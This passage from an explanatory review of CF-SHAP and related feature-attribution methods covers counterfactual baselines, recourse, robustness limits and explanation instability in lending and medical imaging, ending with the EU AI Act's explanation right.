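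The integral is the average slope of the score with respect to feature *i* along the straight line from *x′* to *x*. Like SHAP values, the results add up to *f(x)* − *f(x′)*. But the method only works for models whose score changes smoothly, so it cannot replace SHAP for the tree models in the CF-SHAP tests.

For images, the usual baseline is entirely black. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, explain why this can fail in medicine. Some swallowing disorders show up in pressure recordings as an absence of pressure, with values near zero. A black baseline has the same values there, so *x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ is about zero and the diseased area gets almost no attribution. A counterfactual of the same patient with normal swallowing would have pressure in that area, so the difference would be large.

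Geiger and colleagues generated such counterfactuals in two ways. The first uses an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They adjusted the code until the classifier was 99% confident that the rebuilt image was healthy. The second uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the image and then removes it while steering towards a healthy result.

The baselines were evaluated on 80 pressure recordings, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans in which the diseased area was already marked. The table gives the percentage of attribution that fell outside that area, so lower is better.

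| Baseline or method | Swallowing | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| Blurred copy of the image | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| 50 random training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| 50 random healthy images | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| Counterfactual from autoencoder | 72 | 88 | 61 |
| Counterfactual from diffusion model | 75 | 85 | 60 |
| Image minus autoencoder counterfactual | 87 | 97 | 89 |

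The row for random healthy images is the most relevant to CF-SHAP. Those images come from the opposite class but are otherwise unrelated to the patient, and they perform barely better as reference points than random training images. A reference point tailored to the patient performs better, which supports the idea behind CF-SHAP. But Geiger and colleagues did not test the *nearest* healthy images, and they do not cite CF-SHAP. They mention a 2023 method by Duell and others that used counterfactual baselines for tabular medical records, which are closer to loan data than images are.

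The last row highlights every difference between the image and the counterfactual, whether or not it affects the model. It does much worse than using the same counterfactual as a baseline, which supports combining counterfactuals with attributions.

Averaging over 50 generated counterfactuals instead of using one made little difference, whereas CF-SHAP lost most of its advantage with a single neighbour. This is probably because a generated image keeps most of the patient's anatomy, while a real neighbour differs from the applicant in many accidental ways.

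Even with the best baseline, 60% to 85% of the attribution lay outside the marked area. Some of that may be correct, because a classifier can rely on parts of the image that a doctor would ignore. The measure scores attributions by how well they match medical knowledge, which is not quite the same as how well they explain the model.

### How far a bad baseline can distort the result

Geiger and colleagues also prove a limit on the error. Let *c*\* be a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the patient's image only in the features responsible for the diagnosis. For any other baseline *b*,

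$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; c^*) \rVert \;\le\; \left( \frac{L}{2} \lVert x - c^* \rVert + G \right) \lVert b - c^* \rVert$$

*G* is the steepest slope of the score in any single feature along the paths, and *L* limits how quickly the slopes can change. Moving the baseline has two effects, which correspond to the two terms in the bracket. It changes how far each feature travels, which adds at most *G* times the distance moved. It also shifts the path on which the method measures the slopes, which adds the term with *L*.

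The error therefore shrinks to zero as the baseline approaches the perfect counterfactual. But the formula gives only the maximum error, so a closer baseline is not always better. For example, if a model's score equals its first feature and does not depend on its second, a baseline that is wrong by 10 in the second feature causes no error, while one that is wrong by 1 in the first causes an error of 1. A nearest-neighbour search can likewise choose a worse baseline if its distance measure includes features that the model does not use.

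To test how the baseline affects attributions, Geiger and colleagues pasted tumour-shaped objects into healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect them. The original scan is then the perfect counterfactual. The attributions gradually got worse as they moved the baseline from the original scan, through the generated counterfactuals, to a black image.

### Choosing the comparison by what the user wants

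All of these methods assume that the right reference point is a case close to *x* with a different outcome. Watson (2021), in *Rational Shapley Values*, instead bases the comparison on who wants the explanation. An applicant who hopes to reapply, one who suspects discrimination and a developer looking for errors need different comparisons, even when they ask about the same refusal.

Watson describes these needs with decision theory. A user has possible actions *a*, hypotheses *h* about the world, beliefs *p* that depend on the evidence *E*, and a utility *u* for each combination. The expected utility of an action is

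$$\sum_{h} p(h \mid E)\, u(a, h)$$

One of Watson's examples is a loan applicant deciding whether to sue for discrimination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suing is worth +10 if the model is biased and −2 if it isn't, while not suing is worth 0. If the applicant thinks the chance of bias is 10%, the expected utility of suing is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so it is better not to sue. If an explanation raises that chance to 30%, the expected utility becomes 3 − 1.4 = 1.6, and suing is worthwhile. Comparing the applicant with accepted people of another ethnicity but similar finances could change the decision in this way. CF-SHAP's nearest neighbours, however, might all share the applicant's ethnicity, and ethnicity would then get an attribution of zero.

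The user's aims determine what Watson calls the relevant subspace, the set of cases that may serve as reference points. A case belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

- Its outcome is one that the user wants to compare with, such as acceptance or a better-than-average credit score.
- The features that the user wants to hold fixed, such as age, have suitable values, often the user's own.
- The remaining features vary in a way that suits the question.

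The method then computes Shapley values using only cases from this set. Users can refine their question in several rounds, and a procedure that maximises expected utility selects the attributions. CF-SHAP corresponds roughly to the setting where the user wants the opposite decision, holds nothing fixed and cares about closeness measured in quantiles.

Watson also doubts that distance is a good measure of how hard a change is for someone to make. Because the data and the model are noisy, a counterfactual that is only slightly closer than another is not clearly better. Watson therefore keeps many counterfactuals and, like Albini and colleagues, summarises them with Shapley values.

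Watson allows the remaining features to be filled in from either the marginal or the conditional distribution, and adds a causal model that predicts what would happen if someone changed the fixed features. The causal version suits an applicant who plans to act, because paying off a debt may also change other entries in a credit file. Albini and colleagues suggest causal counterfactuals as future work for CF-SHAP. Watson calls only the causal version "interventional", but much of the SHAP literature uses that name for the marginal one.

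Watson posted the first version in June 2021, four months before the first CF-SHAP preprint, so that version could not have compared the two methods. Both papers appeared at the same conference in 2022. Watson's approach is more flexible but requires much more from the user. Few refused applicants could state their utilities, and even fewer could supply a causal model of their finances. A bank could realistically offer a short menu of questions instead, such as "What would get me accepted?" and "Was I treated like similar people?", and choose a different background set for each.

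## What can go wrong when an applicant acts on the scores

An applicant who picks "What would get me accepted?" from such a menu will probably read the features with the highest scores as advice on what to change. The Shapley formula doesn't guarantee that changing those features would get the applicant accepted, or even that the applicant can change them.

### Reasons without recourse

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, say that an explanation gives "reasons without recourse" when it names features whose change would not reverse the decision. They measured how often this happens in lending, using logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models trained on the HELOC, German Credit and Give Me Some Credit datasets. For each refused person, they listed the four features with the highest scores, because the CFPB recommends giving four reasons in a refusal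 notice.

To get exact answers, they restricted each feature to a limited number of values and wrote down only indisputable rules about how it can change. For example, nobody can choose a new age, and someone without a savings account cannot have money in one. A program could then list every point a person can reach by changing one feature and any others that must change as a result, and run the model on each point.

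The responsiveness score of feature *j* is the share of these points that the model accepts:

$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|} \sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbf{1}[F(x') = 0]$$

The set *R*ⱼ*(x)* contains the points the applicant can reach by changing feature *j*. In one example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would accept the same person with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get the applicant accepted, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

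The score weights every reachable value equally, so paying off all three loans counts as much as paying off one. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting the changes by difficulty if the lender knows which are hard for the applicant.

These results are percentages of the people refused, for XGBoost, the type of model used in the CF-SHAP tests. LIME fits a simple linear model around the case being explained.

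| | HELOC | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change can reverse the decision | 25.3 | 68.2 | 76.0 |
| Only several changes together can | 21.6 | 20.0 | 12.5 |
| No change can | 53.1 | 11.8 | 11.5 |
| SHAP lists a feature that works alone | 17.7 | 0.9 | 56.7 |
| The same, after removing unchangeable features | 20.4 | 32.7 | 69.4 |
| LIME lists a feature that works alone | 6.8 | 0.0 | 58.2 |
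| The same, after removing unchangeable features | 20.0 | 29.5 | 68.4 |

On HELOC, 82.3% of SHAP's lists contained no feature that would reverse the refusal if changed alone, but for three-quarters of the people refused, no such feature existed. Among those whom a single change could help, SHAP listed a working feature for about 70%. That figure is 75% on Give Me Some Credit but only about 1% on German Credit, where only nine of the 36 features can change. Removing the unchangeable features first raises the German Credit figure to 48%, so much of SHAP's failure there comes from listing features that people can't change.

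A working feature on the list may not be enough, because the applicant doesn't know which one it is. None of SHAP's lists for these models contained only features that would work alone. After unchangeable features were removed, 13.2% of the lists on Give Me Some Credit contained only such features, and none did on the other two datasets.

Cheon and colleagues tested only ordinary SHAP and this filtered version, so extending their results to CF-SHAP is an inference. CF-SHAP might do better because it compares applicants with people the model accepts. It would still produce a list of scores for the 53% of refused HELOC applicants who have no recourse, since the search always finds neighbours. But changing one feature at a time would be a hard test for CF-SHAP, which did better in the 2022 simulations when the user changed five features.

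A second experiment kept the original continuous values in Give Me Some Credit and covered 23,459 refused applicants. SHAP listed monthly income for 48.1% of them, but changing income alone could reverse the decision in only 20.6% of those cases. Sometimes the income had to fall, as with one applicant earning 4,100 a month who could get the loan by earning at least 581 less. Another applicant was using 99% of their available credit, and the model would accept them at 66% but not at 55%. CF-SHAP's trends would at least show applicants which direction to move in, but not how far, so this second applicant could easily reduce their credit use too much.

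### When the neighbours are older

CF-SHAP can rank an unchangeable feature first whenever the neighbours differ from the applicant on it. Suppose the linear score from the earlier examples also falls by 0.05 for each year of age, and the bank adjusts the constant so that the 23-year-old applicant still scores 0.5. The threshold is 0. Two invented sets of accepted neighbours give the following attributions.

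| Neighbours | Average age | Average debt ratio | Average history | Age attribution | Debt attribution | History attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, any age | 33 | 38 | 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Nearest aged 23 | 23 | 33 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In the first row, age has the largest attribution, and the applicant can only wait to get older. Deleting age from the list, as in Cheon and colleagues' filtered version of SHAP, wouldn't solve this, because the other two attributions add up to only 0.45 and the score has to fall by more than that. If the applicant matched these neighbours on both debt and history, the score would be 0.05 and the bank would refuse them again. The neighbours got their loans partly because they were older.

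Searching only among accepted 23-year-olds solves this, because everyone then has the same age and age gets a score of exactly zero. Matching these neighbours on debt and history lowers the applicant's model score by 1.45, which is enough for acceptance.

It is nearly three times what the applicant needs, because the 23-year-old neighbours are further away on every other feature. Candidates can also become very scarce. If the bank searches 10,000 cases and accepts half of them, and 2% of those accepted are 23, there are 100 candidates. With *K* = 100, the "nearest" neighbours are then all the accepted 23-year-olds in the sample, however different their finances. Matching on two or three more features could leave no candidates.

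A bank could compromise by allowing neighbours within a few years of the applicant's age, which would leave age with a small attribution. It could also copy the applicant's age into each neighbour and keep those the model still accepts. These altered neighbours would stay close to the applicant but would no longer describe real people. For features that can change in only one direction, such as level of education, the search could include only neighbours whose value the applicant already has or could reach.

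Finding no neighbours can be useful. Cheon and colleagues describe a small dataset on which the most accurate model accepts only people who are under 60 and have savings of at least 60,000. For a 62-year-old with low savings, ordinary CF-SHAP would use younger people with high savings as neighbours. Either the applicant's age or their savings is enough to cause a refusal, so with yes/no outputs each gets a score of ½. The applicant would read the trend as advice to save more, but the model would still refuse them because of their age. A search limited to people over 60 would return nobody, so the bank would know that it had no advice to give.

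Recourse may exist even when the search finds nothing, because the model might accept a combination of values that nobody in the data has. When the features have few enough values, listing every reachable point, as Cheon and colleagues do, can settle whether recourse exists.

### Why similar people can need opposite advice

Two applicants with almost identical finances would presumably expect similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that no attribution method can, for every model, both guarantee them similar advice and always point towards recourse.

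They treat an attribution as an arrow *φ(x)* that starts at the person's current position *x*. The person can move a distance of at most *δ*. Let *T(x)* be the set of points within reach that would satisfy them, for example because the model accepts them there. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever *T(x)* contains at least one point,

$$\varphi(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x)$$

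This requirement is lenient, because the arrow can have any length and point in any direction that would work. If no direction would work, the arrow can be anything. A method is *robust* if the arrow changes continuously with *x*, so that a tiny change in *x* never makes it jump.

The theorem states that some continuous models allow no method with both properties. Its conditions are mild:

- What satisfies the person depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change.
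- There are two outputs such that moving from the first to the second would satisfy the person, while staying at the first would not.
- The possible inputs include a straight line longer than *δ*, along which the person is free to move.

A one-feature model with the score *x*², where higher is better, shows the conflict. Suppose a person wants to raise their score by 1 and can move *x* by at most 2. Someone at −1 has to move left, since moving right by 2 would only take them to 1, which has the same score. Someone at 1 has to move right for the same reason. Anyone between −0.75 and 0.75 can succeed in either direction. The arrow must therefore be negative at −1 and positive at 1. If it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75, where it gives the person no direction even though they could succeed by moving either way.

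Fokkema and colleagues also built an artificial checker that accepts a profile photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. It was inspired by one author's failed attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. For one rejected photo, SHAP gave all the pixels almost the same tiny value. Following that explanation would not change the contrast, although darkening the background would have got the photo accepted.

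The conflict also arises in the small credit tree from earlier, which refuses anyone who has both a debt ratio above 35 and less than six years of history. Some refused applicants can most easily get approved by reducing their debt, and others by building a longer history. The best advice switches abruptly at the boundary between these two groups.

The problem disappears if the accepted cases form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two accepted cases never passes through a refused one. If applicants can change every feature, each refused case has a single nearest accepted point, which moves smoothly as the applicant's features change. Linear scores meet this condition, as would a tree that refused anyone with *either* a debt ratio above 35 *or* less than six years of history. A boosted model made of many trees usually won't, and Fokkema and colleagues expect problems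 with most non-trivial models.

They discuss several ways around the result. One is to tolerate jumps at the few points where two routes are equally short, but everyone near such a point closely resembles someone who gets very different advice. Another is to use only very simple models. A third is to explain the decision using new, more abstract features for which the score is linear. They also suggest showing the person many or all of the directions that would work, because a set of options can change gradually even when the single best option cannot. If they have to choose between recourse and robustness, they put recourse first, which seems right for a refused applicant.

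CF-SHAP guarantees neither property, and the theorem rules out any refinement that would guarantee both for every model. But CF-SHAP is well suited to offering a set of options, because the neighbours already contain them. A bank could group the neighbours by their attributions, as Merrick and Taly did with bicycle rentals, and send the applicant one short list based on people with less debt and another based on people with a longer history.

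### How much one neighbour can change

Averaging over many neighbours makes CF-SHAP's attributions fairly steady as long as the applicant and the model stay the same. Each attribution is the average of its values against the single neighbours, so if person *b* replaces person *a* among the *K* neighbours, it changes by

$$\frac{1}{K}\big[\phi_i(b) - \phi_i(a)\big]$$

If one neighbour replaces another, and debt's attribution is 0.6 against the old neighbour and 0.2 against the new one, debt's average attribution falls by 0.004 with 100 neighbours, 0.04 with ten and 0.4 with one. When the model's score is a probability, the attribution against any single neighbour lies between −1 and 1, so replacing one of 100 neighbours can change the average by at most 0.02.

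This covers the case where a bank adds one record to the data it searches, which can displace at most one neighbour, apart from slight shifts in the quantiles. It doesn't cover a change in the applicant's own values, which may change the value computed against every neighbour at once and, with decision trees, may make it jump.

The sign of a derived trend can flip after a very small change in the neighbours. Suppose an applicant earns £28,000 and their 100 neighbours earn £28,010 on average. If a neighbour earning £30,000 is replaced by one earning £27,000, the average drops by £30 to £27,980. The income attribution barely changes, but the trend switches from "earn more" to "earn less".

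A large *K* makes the attributions steadier, but when neighbours lie on both sides of an applicant, their average may not point towards any of them.

### Explanations that change when nothing else does

Ordinary SHAP can be much less steady, even for the same applicant and the same model. Hwang and colleagues call this explanation multiplicity. In their example, a neural network gives a German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. The top three features were the size of the loan, the number of existing credits and the length of the loan in one run, but savings, the checking account and credit history in another. An applicant acting on the top three would therefore work on entirely different things depending on which run the bank used.

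To measure how common this is, they explained each case five times, drawing 100 new reference points each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The results for the FT-Transformer, a type of neural network, varied greatly between two credit datasets.

| | German Credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cases tested | 198 | 9,000 |
| Pairs of runs that disagreed on the top feature | 4.4% | 42.9% |
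| Cases where the five runs did not all agree on it | 8.1% | 67.7% |

Using more reference points reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 49% of the pairs with 100 reference points and in 19% with 1,600. Nearly all of these explanations counted as stable under the usual check, which measures the straight-line distance between two sets of attributions. When several features have similar attributions, a tiny change can alter their order, which is what an applicant sees.

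Hwang and colleagues discuss three sources of variation in the scores. The first is training, since a model trained again from a different random start may weigh the features differently. The second is the random choice of reference points. The third arises when there are too many groups of features to try. Their version of German Credit has 16 features and therefore 65,536 groups, of which Kernel SHAP used at most 1,024.

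CF-SHAP's neighbour search removes the second source if it covers the whole training set and always breaks ties the same way. The exact algorithm for decision trees removes the third. The 2022 tests did not fully meet the first condition because they searched at most 10,000 randomly drawn cases, so each new draw from the Lending Club data would produce different neighbours. A lender can avoid this by searching all its records or by keeping the same sample.

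Neither remedy helps when the lender retrains the model. Retraining may cause more trouble for CF-SHAP than for ordinary SHAP because it can change the neighbours as well as the scores. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, which did not include CF-SHAP, retraining generally caused more disagreement than new reference points did on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones. A fixed neighbour search should therefore help most at a lender with a lot of data, if the same pattern holds for CF-SHAP.

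An explanation can be the same every time and still be poor. The ranking also depends on the choice of *K* and the distance measure, which rerunning the same search won't show.

### Models that differ exactly where it matters

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves the result that made the 2022 simulations necessary. For one applicant and one feature, any behaviour of the model near the applicant's value can occur with any attribution. This is possible because the attribution also depends on the model's scores at the reference points, and changing those scores can raise or lower the attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore can't tell whether raising the feature helps or hurts.

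The proof assumes that some reference points lie outside the neighbourhood and that the type of model is flexible enough to behave differently in different regions. It does not cover CF-SHAP, because CF-SHAP's neighbours depend on the model, but the same thing can happen with CF-SHAP. In the next example, an applicant has a value of 5 on the only feature, the threshold is 0.5, and the nearest accepted case has a value of 8.

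| Feature value | 5 (applicant) | 6 | 8 (neighbour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score under model A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Score under model B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

With this neighbour, CF-SHAP gives the feature an attribution of 0.5 and an upward trend under both models. An applicant who raises the feature to 6 gets closer to acceptance under model A and further away under model B.

If the applicant goes all the way to 8, both models accept them. Ordinary SHAP doesn't guarantee even that, because its reference points may be people the model refuses. This gives CF-SHAP a real but modest advantage. When a neighbour differs from the applicant on many features, the applicant is certain to be accepted only by matching all of them, and a short list leaves some out.

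The problem also arises outside contrived models. One proposition concerns a family of one-feature models, *axⁿ* − *x*, where *a* comes from a normal distribution. For a suitable choice of reference points, the sign of the attribution at *x* = 1 differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of the models. In experiments with neural networks on eight standard datasets, SHAP did about as well as guessing at predicting whether raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range would increase the output more. On the simple tabular datasets, LIME and the slope of the model's output could do better. The experiments did not test CF-SHAP or the tree models that lenders often use.

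The suggested alternative is to run the model many times on changed inputs and see how its output changes. Responsiveness scores work this way, and so did the simulated user in the CF-SHAP tests. Before sending out a CF-SHAP list, a bank could likewise run the model with each suggested change to the applicant's data and remove the changes that do not help. Since the bank has the model, this would take very little work.

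### Changes that bring other changes

Even that check can be wrong if the bank changes one number and leaves the rest alone, because features affect one another. The earlier applicant had a debt ratio of 40, five years of credit history and a score of 0.5. CF-SHAP gave debt the larger attribution, and cutting the debt ratio to 34 would lower the score to −0.1, which is enough for approval. But if the applicant does this by paying off and closing their oldest account, and that shortens the recorded history to four years, the score is 3.4 − 2 − 1 = 0.4 and the bank refuses the loan again.

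CF-SHAP doesn't account for how changing one feature affects others. Its mixtures combine values from two people as if each value could change independently, and Albini and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user changes features this way too. The neighbours' data don't reveal these effects either. People with less debt may also have longer credit histories, but this doesn't show that paying off a debt lengthens anyone's history.

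Cheon and colleagues include effects that are certain. They write the new position as

$$x' = x + v + z(v)$$

where *v* is the change the person makes to one feature and *z(v)* is everything that changes as a result. An applicant who waits two years for a longer credit history, for example, will also be two years older. Rules like this are easy to write down. What closing an account does to a particular person's file is harder to know, and Cheon and colleagues warn that assumptions about cause and effect are difficult to check for individuals.

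### What the law asks for

Neither the US rules on refused credit nor Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires a lender to offer recourse. Cheon and colleagues say the US refusal notices are meant to reveal discrimination, let people correct errors in their data, and show them how to succeed next time. But the lender only has to give the principal reasons, and a true reason may be one the applicant can't change.

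These purposes can call for different explanations. Comparing a 23-year-old only with other 23-year-olds gives better advice but hides any penalty for being young, which may be one of the real reasons for the refusal. With XGBoost on HELOC, responsiveness scores would produce a list for only about a quarter of the people refused. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding such lists from people with no recourse and alerting developers or regulators instead, but the lender would still have to give reasons to everyone it refuses. The safest course for a lender is probably to send two lists, one of reasons and one of changes that it has checked by running the model.

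Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including those for credit assessment. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it need not include a way to reverse the decision. According to National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay applies to the obligations of companies that use such systems as well as those that supply them. It is less clear whether the amendment also delays the right to an explanation, because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems but is in a different part of the Act from the delayed rules.
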